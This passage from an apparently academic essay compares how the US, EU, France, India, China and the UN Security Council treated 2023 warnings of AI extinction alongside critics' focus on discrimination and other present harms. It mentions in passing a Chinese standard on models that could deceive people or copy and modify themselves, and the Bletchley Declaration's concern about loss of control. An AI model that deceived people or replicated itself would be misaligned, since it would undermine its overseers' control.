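| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 |

Regulation was mentioned alongside risk more than nine times as often as alongside threat, and only once alongside an adversary. An official using threat language might say that China will use AI to attack the power grid, so America must build stronger AI first. An official using risk language might say that a faulty AI system could cut off the power, so electricity companies must test it. Risk language leads more naturally to rules, which can cover a biased hiring program as well as a dangerous model.

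Biden's 2023 order mostly used the language of risk. Regulation made up 20.32 percent of its codings and militarization 1.60 percent. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, had figures of 3.34 and 10.67 percent and referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's purpose explains much of the difference, since a security commission looks for adversaries. They also noticed that most of the threat-based texts came from Donald Trump's first term, but they had too few documents to say whether the president mattered more than the institution.

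The study has other limits. A long report adds far more to its totals than the one-sentence extinction statement does, because the totals count passages. Both researchers worked at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the study, so they were not neutral about whether such risks deserve attention. The study also has no figures for discrimination or bias, so it cannot be used to measure the critics' influence.

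Drug and aircraft makers normally report test results to the government, so Biden's requirement that AI companies do the same could fit within ordinary politics, without the language of emergency. But a system in which governments register and control every AI model above a certain level of ability would probably require people to accept AI as a security threat first.

### The change of government in 2025

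Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the order's measures on privacy, discrimination and disruption to jobs. The revocation ended the legal basis for those measures and for the duty to report on the largest models, so people worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction both lost parts of their programmes.

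Three weeks later, Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He advised governments to be suspicious when a large, established company asks for safety rules, because the rules might benefit the company more than the public.

AI ethics researchers had used this industry-interest claim to argue that companies should not choose which rules they face, and that governments should regulate the harms companies were already causing. Vance used it to argue for fewer rules of any kind. The critics' programme also depends on believing that governments should restrict employers, police forces and software companies, so a politician who doubts that has no reason to adopt the programme just because he finds extinction warnings unconvincing.

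The administration's own aims left little room for it. According to *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a government website, the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* summarises a plan to remove regulations, consider states' AI rules when distributing federal money, and review past actions of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Under the plan, the government's standards institute was also to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. Many critics had wanted governments to spend more time on these subjects.

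In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, objecting that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. The critics had used "bias" to mean that a system treated people unfairly because of their race or sex. The administration was more worried that efforts to prevent this would build a political bias into AI. A White House proposal from 2026 would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

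Some protections survived. The action plan included safeguards against deepfakes and retraining for workers. In April 2025 the budget office replaced Biden's guidance on government use of AI, but still required agencies to test systems that have a large effect on people's rights or safety. The action plan also continued to address severe dangers, with national security assessments of AI models and measures against biological weapons. These measures were mainly meant to protect the country, as Sears would have expected, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such measures can protect other people too. A safeguard that stops an American model from helping to design a pathogen makes everyone safer.

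### Voluntary rules and a consumer protection inquiry

In 2026 the government became more involved with the most capable models without accepting the extinction warning. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that a June order asked companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess such models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the main AI companies met officials at the White House in August to settle a voluntary framework.

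Trump's language became more hostile in September. He said that a strong, smart president was the only "guardrail" AI needs (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*), and called himself the "Hoax Buster" in an attack on AI "doomers" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He went further than Vance had in his speech by dismissing warnings of disaster as false as well as unhelpful. These statements are the clearest rejection by an American president of the framing of AI as a risk to all of humanity.

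On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Critics had warned for years that extinction talk would lead to the companies supervising themselves, but the president who brought this about called such talk a hoax.

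A day later, news emerged that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, an inquiry it had begun that summer. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, connected the inquiry with scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had issued subpoenas, which Curi (2026) had revealed in *Scoop*. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

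The FTC was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Misleading customers about a product's security, for instance, is deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency can apply both tests by examining what a company promised, what its systems did and who was harmed, without estimating the chance of extinction.

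Critics had long asked for this approach. Harris had said in London that existing consumer protection laws applied to AI companies, and the civil society participants at Bletchley Park had wanted governments to enforce such laws. There is no sign that their arguments prompted the inquiry, though, and the incidents are enough to explain it. The FTC has not announced any finding against either company. Its reported requests cover security and privacy, but not whether AI systems discriminate against people looking for work or a home, which the critics also wanted examined.

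## The European Union: conflicting statements and a law already drafted

While American regulators applied existing consumer law to AI companies, the European Union was already two years into writing a new AI law when the extinction warnings appeared. The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, had published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own version in December 2022, and the elected European Parliament was finishing another in the spring of 2023. Between June and September 2023, three members of the Commission made conflicting comments on the extinction warning or the proposed pause.

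### Three commissioners and three audiences

Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's competition chief, came closest to the critics' view. Her BBC interview, *Discrimination bigger concern from AI than human extinction, says EU*, came out on 14 June 2023, the day Parliament voted on its version of the Act. She said a risk of extinction "may exist, but I think the likelihood is quite small". She was more worried that a bank or a local social services department would use AI that discriminated against people because of their gender, colour or postcode.

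Vestager also thought a pause was unrealistic, because nobody could enforce it and some developers would use the time to get ahead. This objection is separate from her view of extinction, since someone terrified of AI could share it.

Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, spoke to readers of the French newspaper *Le Parisien* four days later. In *Artificial intelligence*, the Commission's version of the interview, Breton (2023) said that "now is not the time to press the pause button". He did not mention extinction. He compared AI to the car, saying that after accidents people wrote road safety rules and kept using cars. He also repeatedly promised start-ups legal certainty. He was about to fly to San Francisco to discuss a voluntary "AI Pact" with Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman.

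In her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament on 13 September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), warned members not to underestimate "the very real threats" and read out the whole extinction statement, six weeks before Rishi Sunak did. She named no other danger from AI, and mentioned disinformation and loss of privacy only as problems the internet had already caused.

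Von der Leyen's proposals were as ordinary as Sunak's. She wanted an international panel on AI like the one on climate change, called the AI Act "pro-innovation", and offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as evidence that extinction warnings were already affecting policy. The speech shows that the warning had reached the top of the Commission, but she did not ask for any change to the AI Act in response.

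Vestager qualified the warning, von der Leyen adopted it, and Breton rejected a pause without discussing extinction. Vestager and von der Leyen differed on which danger to put first, but they did not directly contradict each other about extinction, since someone could think it unlikely and still call preventing it a global priority. Their difference had little practical effect in 2023 because all three wanted Parliament and the member states to pass the same law quickly.

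By April 2024 Vestager had moved somewhat closer to von der Leyen. In a lecture at Princeton she said that general-purpose AI was "challenging humanity", according to Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer* (2024). She compared the moment to 1955, shortly before governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency. But she also spoke of "individual existential risks" from AI that helps decide on jobs, loans and medical treatment, and thought dealing with these first would make threats to humanity easier to address. Kamala Harris had used "existential" in the same way five months earlier, though she had not said which kind of threat governments should address first.

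### What the law covered before the warnings

The AI Act is a hard test of the critics' influence because the Commission had put present harms at the centre of it long before anyone wrote the pause letter. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report on industry lobbying published that February, set out four levels:

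| Level of risk | Examples | What the draft required |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, manipulation, some facial recognition | A ban |
| High | AI used in education, employment, justice and immigration | An assessment that the system meets the law's requirements |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition | Openness about the use of AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | A voluntary code of conduct |

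British unions complained in October 2023 that ministers were neglecting the problem of employers letting algorithms fire people. The European Commission had proposed strict rules for AI in employment two and a half years earlier. When Vestager ranked discrimination above extinction as a risk, she was describing the priorities of that draft law.

The 2021 draft had a large gap. Its main duties depended on how people used a system, so they hardly applied to a developer who sold a model with no particular use in mind. If a bank had bought a language model and adapted it to assess loan applications, the bank would have had to meet the high-risk rules, although only the developer knew what data had gone into the model. Most of what lawmakers added in 2023 was meant to close this gap.

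### Critics and the Future of Life Institute ask for similar rules

FLI had wanted to close the gap since 2021, two years before it organised the pause letter. In the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) welcomed a proposal from France, then chairing the Council, to bring general-purpose AI into the law. FLI had just held a workshop on the subject for assistants to members of the European Parliament (MEPs). Jones argued that the change would help with gender and racial bias in existing models and encourage safety as models became more powerful.

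Digital rights groups wanted the same thing. In October 2022, five months before the pause letter, FLI joined nine other organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, in a letter to MEPs, *Call for better protections of people affected* (2022). They pointed out that one model could support several hundred applications, so a fault in it would spread to all of them. The few companies that built such models had the money and staff to fix them. The harms the groups listed included anti-Muslim bias, encouragement of self-harm and leaks of personal data, but not extinction.

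The version the member states agreed on that December placed some duties on developers of general-purpose AI. But unless a developer had reason to expect misuse, it could largely avoid them by stating in the instructions that nobody should use the system for high-risk purposes.

In April 2023, some of the best-known critics of the pause letter objected to this exception. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued that the law should cover general-purpose models because they had already caused harm. Such models had produced hate speech and repeated people's phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. A business that builds on a model usually cannot inspect the model's training data, so it cannot remove faults that come from that data. Gebru and her colleagues thought a disclaimer would work no better than the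 privacy notices that had failed to inform people how companies use their data. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* reported that 57 organisations and individuals had added their names.

FLI published its own position that July, written by Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*. The two documents overlap a good deal:

| Issue | Gebru and colleagues, April | Brakel and Uuk, July |
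|---|---|---|
| Harms | Hate speech, discrimination, loss of privacy | Discrimination and disinformation, but also chemical, biological and cyber weapons |
| Systems to cover | A broad range, including statistical models that help allocate welfare benefits | A broad range, including future systems that act and plan |
| Disclaimers | No escape from responsibility | No escape from responsibility |
| Checks | Wide scrutiny, without reliance on narrow tests | Assessment by outside bodies, and checks by developers on their customers |

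Timnit Gebru had accused FLI of fearmongering weeks before the April brief, but in Brussels she and FLI both wanted the same companies held responsible for their models. This supports Brauner and Chan's argument that one set of rules can address both present harms and extinction risk. Gebru and FLI agreed less about testing, and lawmakers still had to decide which risks developers should look for.

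In November 2023, Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* accused the large technology companies of lobbying to leave advanced AI unregulated. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico report, described Google and Microsoft as having lost arguments over the Act to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the organisation behind the pause letter, although some people in Brussels worried that FLI's fears could distract from more pressing problems. The companies' lobbying counts against a simple version of the claim that extinction warnings served the industry's interests, because in Europe FLI was asking for duties that the biggest developers were trying to avoid.

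### How Parliament used the pause letter

On 17 April 2023, twelve MEPs replied to the pause letter in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They came from political groups ranging from the Greens to the conservatives, and included Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the two rapporteurs who led Parliament's work on the Act. They disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted what they called its "core message", that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". This reading was generous, because the letter's main demand was to pause training of the most powerful models.

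The MEPs promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". They also asked von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a global AI summit, seven weeks before Sunak announced his own.

The MEPs' reply is the clearest sign that either 2023 warning reached the people drafting the Act. Yet they said that the arrival and rapid improvement of powerful AI had made them reconsider their work. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, also found that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised EU legislators. Parliament was reportedly considering duties for developers before the MEPs wrote, so the pause letter probably added urgency to a plan that already existed.

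Parliament voted on 14 June for a version that required foundation-model developers to follow rules on governance, reporting and transparency, but left out the amendment OpenAI had lobbied against. European companies protested in an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, that these rules would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". France and some other governments also resisted binding rules for foundation models during the final negotiations, but the rules survived in a different form.

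The Act that became law in 2024 sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of nearly all such models must document how they work, give information to businesses that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold only very large training runs reach.

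Both sides could accept the term "systemic risk". Gebru and colleagues had called the risks of general-purpose models "inherently systemic" because they affect individuals and whole populations, and Brakel and Uuk wrote of "systemic harms to society as a whole". The Act's introductory text mentions weapons, loss of human control, discrimination and disinformation among the risks to consider. It describes a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city" but does not mention extinction.

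The computing threshold suited people worried about catastrophe better than it suited the critics, because it misses programs that use little computing power, such as those that score benefit claims. The monitoring that Brauner and Chan proposed would miss them too. For harms from such programs, the critics depended on the Act's older rules for high-risk uses, which the EU postponed in 2026.

### The postponement of 2026

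The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package to simplify EU rules. After negotiations with Parliament, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. By early December, the main parts of the Act stood as follows:

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
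| General-purpose models | In force, with no postponement |
| Openness about chatbots and deepfakes | In force since 2 August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems to mark their output |
| "Nudification" and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Banned since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
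| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028 |

The attention claim seems to predict this pattern. The EU kept the rules most relevant to catastrophe but delayed by 16 months the Act's main protections for job applicants whom an algorithm rejects unfairly. The order of events also fits, since lawmakers strengthened the rules on powerful models after the extinction warnings and later postponed the older rules.

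But the reasons for the delay had little to do with extinction. Lawmakers wrote in the amendment that technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities, and keeping the original date could greatly increase costs. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) also described the change as part of an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness".

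Outsiders were blunter. Politico's *The EU promised to lead on regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that the EU was backing away under pressure from the United States and technology companies. Six months earlier, Csernatoni's *The EU’s AI Power Play* (2025) had warned that a turn towards deregulation threatened democratic oversight. As part of that turn, the EU had already dropped a proposed law that would have let consumers seek compensation for harm from AI, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. These accounts explain the delay better than the late standards do. The lack of standards made it difficult to apply the rules on time, but a government more committed to the rules might have chosen a shorter delay or issued temporary guidance.

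It is also doubtful that work on powerful models took staff away from the high-risk rules. European standards organisations were writing the missing standards, and national governments were responsible for the missing authorities, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Some officials may have had to choose between the two tasks, but showing that extinction talk caused the delay would require evidence that people or money moved from the high-risk rules to work on powerful models.

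A simpler explanation is that the rules on general-purpose models escaped because they already applied and affected only a small number of developers, many of them American. The high-risk rules had yet to take effect and would have reached many European businesses, including small ones that politicians were keen to protect. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that industry had weakened even the surviving rules, including protection against bias and social harm, by lobbying over the code of practice that explains how developers can comply.

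Talk of extinction may have had some effect on that code. Bareis and colleagues point out that in October 2024 the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 warnings, to chair one of the groups drafting it. As chair, he had far more direct influence over the details than von der Leyen's speech did. His appointment does not show that he sidelined concerns about discrimination, and the law he was helping to apply already required attention to several kinds of risk.

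The new ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to create realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, shows that lawmakers could still act quickly on a present harm. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traced the ban to worldwide outrage that year over images produced by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The ban also covers general image generators if people can predictably and repeatedly use them to make such images and their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs responsible for the amendment, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that he was proud Parliament had "fought for the ban".

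The victims of these images could see what had happened to them and which product had caused it, while someone rejected by a hiring program may never learn that a program was involved. This difference probably had more influence than fear of extinction on which present harm got a new law in 2026 and which had to wait. The same amendment also made it easier for companies to use sensitive personal data to check for bias, but did not require these checks.

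### The Commission and Parliament compared

The Commission did not move towards the critics' position in 2023. Vestager's view fitted the 2021 draft, and von der Leyen's speech went in the opposite direction. Breton said he had consulted NGOs, trade unions and researchers while preparing the draft, which gave people concerned about discrimination a way to influence it. But that consultation took place before the letters were written, so it could not have included criticism of them. Gebru and colleagues addressed their April brief to EU policymakers, but that does not show that it influenced the Commission.

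Vestager's language is the best evidence that the critics influenced the EU. In 2023 she made a mild version of the speculation claim, and in 2024 she used "existential" much as Meredith Whittaker had. But she didn't accuse anyone in either interview of using extinction talk to divert attention or help industry. The Commission's existing draft law and its wish to attract AI businesses are enough to explain what she and Breton said.

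Parliament did add to its plans in the spring of 2023, and its members had more visible contact with both sides. FLI had briefed their assistants, and rights groups wrote to them repeatedly. That October, campaigners sent *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), which urged Benifei and Tudorache to defend limits on AI in policing, migration and national security. But Parliament was already strict on these matters, and Vestager had complained in June that it wanted to ban live facial recognition almost completely.

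The MEPs came closest to the distraction critique with the phrase "more alarmist statements." They used it two and a half weeks after Gebru and her co-authors had accused FLI of fearmongering, so they may have borrowed the idea, but it is also a common reaction to a letter about machines replacing humanity. The MEPs used the letter to justify regulating the companies, and did not argue that it distracted from discrimination or served those companies.

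Two months after Gebru, Hanna and Kak's brief, Parliament voted to regulate foundation models, which gave them part of what they wanted. Parliament might well have voted the same way without their brief, because FLI had been asking for similar rules since 2021 and ChatGPT had made the gap in the draft hard to ignore.

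## France, India and China: other reasons to refuse or qualify the warning

In November 2023 France tried to keep rules on foundation models out of the EU's AI Act, although Timnit Gebru and the Future of Life Institute had asked for such rules. French ministers rarely mentioned extinction, and a government commission later dismissed it as a "horror scenario". India's technology minister complained that the Bletchley Park summit was demonising AI. China signed the summit's declaration and demanded equal access to AI. All three positions resemble parts of the distraction critique, but each government also had strong reasons of its own.

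### France and its national champion

A week after the extinction statement, Jean-François Portarrieu, a member of the French parliament, warned ministers of considerable risks if people lost control of AI. He added that opaque algorithms were already affecting access to jobs and credit. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, talked mostly about building French AI. He called the development of French and European models an "ardent obligation" and promised to balance protecting citizens with encouraging innovation, according to *Intelligence artificielle*, the Assemblée nationale's record of the exchange. He did not want Europe to depend on powerful private interests. Many critics also feared concentrated power, but they wanted to restrain the companies that held it, whereas Barrot wanted France to have such companies too.

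The following week Arthur Mensch, head of the Paris start-up Mistral AI, questioned President Emmanuel Macron on stage at the VivaTech trade fair. Mistral had just raised €105 million. Mensch said the rules under discussion in the European Parliament could hamper innovation, and Macron replied that America and China were moving much faster than Europe, according to the French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023). The law firm Kramer Levin quotes him as saying "The priority is to accelerate" when asked about the AI Act. Macron also announced €500 million for five to ten AI research and training centres, according to the French government's *France 2030* (2023).

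That autumn the argument moved to the negotiations over the Act. On 9 November some member states objected to any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives left the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). A week later the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted Mensch comparing these models to the programming language C. People can write malicious software in C, but governments ban that software rather than the language. The next day, Macron told a start-up event that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to the Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023).

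A programming language has no training data, so the comparison with C leaves out the faults that AI models inherit from their training data, which Gebru and her colleagues had described in April. France was therefore arguing against the critics on the main question in these negotiations.

Similar wording does not prove that Macron took his position from Mistral, or that Kamala Harris took hers from the people she met, but Macron's contact with Mistral is easier to trace. Fortune (2023) reported that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been Macron's digital minister until the year before, was leading the company's lobbying. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, argued with him online about whether former ministers should lobby on their old subjects. Europe's creative industries were lobbying the other way, because they wanted developers to disclose whose work had trained the models. The final Act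 partly met this demand by requiring a public summary of the training data.

The French government probably needed little persuading from Mistral. After a report in 2018, five years before the company was founded, France had adopted a national AI strategy backed by €1.5 billion. Macron was still unhappy after negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. He said in Toulouse that Europe was trying to regulate "things that we no longer produce or invent" (Brussels Signal, 2023). His government nevertheless supported the compromise in February 2024.

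Ministers did discuss present harms. In April 2024 they answered a question from another member, Emmanuelle Ménard, about jobs and a Snapchat chatbot that gave children disturbing advice on sex. She had asked it 11 months earlier. In their reply, in the Assemblée nationale's *Les dangers de l'intelligence artificielle*, they called the public's fears legitimate and listed laws and training programmes, but did not mention extinction. Several of the measures were older than the critique, including the EU's Digital Services Act and a French research centre on AI at work, which opened in 2021.

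The French text closest to the critique is *AI: Our Ambition for France* (French Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2024), published in March 2024. Its first chapter is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". The report states that today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity, "contrary to the horror scenarios put forward by some", although most people who signed the extinction statement were worried about later systems. It also lists harms that the critics would have recognised, such as reproducing stereotypes, leaking confidential information and concentrating technology in a few hands.

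The commission's main fear was economic decline. It warned that France risked "losing control of our future", by which it meant losing control to America and China rather than to AI. It proposed €5 billion of public investment a year for five years and faster access to health data for AI developers. It also wanted a World AI Organization that would set binding standards and include researchers, citizens and unions in running it. The Bletchley Park summit had offered these groups a smaller role.

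The commission's members included Mensch, O, Yann LeCun of Meta and a trade union official. LeCun had already accused rival companies of attempting regulatory capture. France's dismissal of the warning may therefore owe something to the critique, but more likely to LeCun and Mistral's version than to that of Gebru or the unions. TIME notes that Mensch, like LeCun, opposed limits on developers who give their models away.

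### From safety to action in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The summit dropped "safety" from its name, which suited a government that wanted more AI sooner. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing declaration, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which Abiri cites, but the United States and Britain did not.

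The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the declaration are closer to the language of rights groups than the title of a summit on frontier safety is. But the declaration was not binding, and the French government put its effort into €109 billion of promised investment, most of it private. In a speech published on Vie publique, an official French website, the speaker says that France wants to speed up and close the gap, and is using the €109 billion to do so. Companies got data centres, which suggests that they had more effect on French policy than rights groups did. The two sides were not always opposed, since a French data centre could also run public services that rights groups wanted.

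J. D. Vance used the same summit to argue against heavy regulation, and France had reasons to listen that were unrelated to his view of extinction risk. Abiri argues that governments give up safety rules because they believe moving fast will win them a lasting lead. He thinks they are wrong, because the measured gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. His argument is mostly about those two countries, but it could also weaken the case for light regulation in France. If rivals can catch up that quickly, a country that is behind may lose little by regulating.

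By the summer of 2026, the French had a new reason to worry about depending on foreign AI. Maddyness, a French site that covers start-ups, reported that the United States had suspended foreign users' access to some of Anthropic's tools. Days later LeCun, who had by then left Meta, said at VivaTech that governments were right to want sovereignty over AI. People could object to a foreign government being able to switch off their software whether they feared extinction or thought the idea absurd.

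### India objects to "demonising" AI

India changed its position on regulating AI in the months when the two warnings and the critique appeared. In April 2023 the government said it would not regulate AI, because it wanted to encourage innovation and perhaps lead the world in the technology. In June its technology ministry said it would regulate after all, "through the prism of user harm", as the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar put it. AsiaGlobal Online, which describes the reversal, also quotes him saying that AI posed a minimal threat to jobs for the time being, a less worried view than the British unions held.

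The timing is consistent with influence from the critics, but Chandrasekhar gave a different explanation after he returned from Bletchley Park. At a conference in Bengaluru, he said that the world had failed for ten years to notice the toxicity and crime on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Storyboard18, an Indian business site, reports that he wanted a global framework and legal accountability for platforms. He said self-regulation was a train that had "left the station many months or even years ago".

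In the same talk he said that countries at Bletchley had focused so much on safety that they were "creating a narrative that is demonising AI". Of the officials in these countries, he came closest to the critics' combination of views, since he both disliked the doomsday talk and wanted the law to hold companies responsible.

Chandrasekhar disliked extinction talk for nearly the opposite reason to critics such as Emily Bender. She thought it made AI look more powerful than it was, while he called AI "the greatest invention of our time" and thought the summit was giving it a bad name. Someone who had been reading Bender would be unlikely to defend AI in those words. He credited no researcher in the reported remarks, and India's long dispute with social media companies is enough to explain his interest in user harm.

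India still signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it qualified the warning rather than refusing it. In November 2025 its technology ministry published AI guidelines that relied mainly on existing laws. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, the first of these summits in a developing country. The organisers emphasised access to AI and its use for development, consistent with the hope of leadership the government had expressed in April 2023.

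Holding the summit in Delhi partly answered the complaint about exclusion, because governments that had been guests at Bletchley Park had more say over the programme. But a farmer may still have no chatbot that speaks her language, or no way to challenge a program that stops her benefits. Development ministries tend to concentrate on access to AI, while the 2023 critics wrote mostly about power over decisions. Wider access would not let the farmer challenge the program, and it could make wrongful decisions more common if officials buy more software without giving people a right of appeal.

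### China signs at Bletchley Park

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote its main proposals in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. China called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, holding talks within the United Nations on an institution to govern AI, and sharing AI technology on open-source terms. It also said that "no country should be left behind".

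China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Signing did not commit China to Rishi Sunak's reading of that sentence, and a government can accept that AI might escape control while caring more about whether foreign rivals will sell it chips.

Chinese rules also cover both possible future dangers and present ones. In 2024 a national standards committee told companies to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The same document told companies to suspend users who entered three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day, and listed incitement against the state among the main risks. Rights groups would count some of these rules on current AI use as a present harm, so a government that puts today's problems first does not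 necessarily agree with the critics of extinction warnings.

Most of the Westerners visibly involved in Chinese discussions had signed the extinction warnings. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed joint statements with senior Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, through a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to one 2024 statement, unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The scientists were not speaking for their governments, but some of the Chinese participants came from institutions that advise officials.

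None of the Chinese texts that Wasil and Durgin quote repeats the distraction critique. This is only weak evidence that the critique was absent from the Chinese debate, because they looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to represent the whole debate. Still, China's demands for access and sovereignty can be explained without reference to Bender or Gebru.

### Fifteen governments on one day

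On 18 July 2023 Britain convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. It is a useful comparison because 15 governments spoke on the same morning, seven weeks after the extinction statement. India was not on the council that year. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), shows how differently they treated catastrophe:

| Government | On catastrophe | What else it wanted |
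|---|---|---|
| Britain | Spoke of minimising "the risks to humanity" | A summit on AI safety that autumn |
| Mozambique | Would back a treaty if credible evidence of existential risk emerged | Privacy law and shared technology |
| Ecuador | Asked how to ensure that AI serves people rather than destroys them | A binding international framework |
| China | Wanted humans to be able to press a "pause button" | Equal access and no "exclusive small clubs" |
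| Brazil | Gave a stern warning about AI and weapons of mass destruction | Debate in the General Assembly |
| United States | Did not mention extinction | Action on bias, disinformation and human rights abuses |
| France | Did not mention extinction | Rules on autonomous weapons and action on disinformation |
| Russia | Thought the link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial" | No supranational oversight |

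Brazil's ambassador came closest to the theory of securitization when he asked the Security Council "not to overly securitize the topic". He thought AI's main effects would come from peaceful uses, which were better discussed in the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. Ghana also wanted the wider UN membership involved. Both countries had a clear interest in this, because neither has a permanent seat or a veto on the council.

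Russia's speech shared a theme with Gebru's criticism, but that is little evidence that they were making the same argument. Russia's delegate complained that digital technology was concentrating wealth in a small elite, and said technology billionaires had $2.1 trillion between them. Gebru could have agreed with much of that, but the delegate also accused Western intelligence agencies of manipulating social media and wanted each state to control AI within its own borders.

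No delegate named any of the 2023 critics. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, mentioned that AI's creators had warned of existential risks and that the UN's human rights chief was alarmed about bias and surveillance. He recommended dealing with existing problems while building the capacity to respond to future ones. Seth Lazar and his co-authors had recommended much the same in May, but a careful official addressing 15 governments that disagree might recommend it anyway.

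The choice of the two outside speakers supports the exclusion claim. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked governments not to leave AI to companies and warned of "regulatory capture". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the extinction statement, told the council that both near-term and long-term AI could cause human extinction. The council heard from no union, rights group or community that AI had already harmed. Switzerland's delegate quoted Zeng, who shared the fear of extinction, and no delegate repeated the views of any other researcher from Asia, Africa or Latin America.

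Critics from those regions were making arguments that some of the delegates would have welcomed. Caesar Atuire, a Ghanaian philosopher, was one of the bioethicists who wrote *AI and the falling sky*, which used Mozambique as an example of a country missing from AI's data. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister had already told the council that data, computing power, electricity and skills were unevenly spread around the world. The bioethicists did not submit their paper until November, so the minister cannot have taken the point from them, and governments in poorer countries could see the lack of electricity for themselves.

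### What officials mean by "safety"

Shared vocabulary is poor evidence of influence if governments use the same words to mean different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) examined how official texts from the EU, the United States and China used shared terms between 2023 and 2025. The texts included the AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's October initiative.

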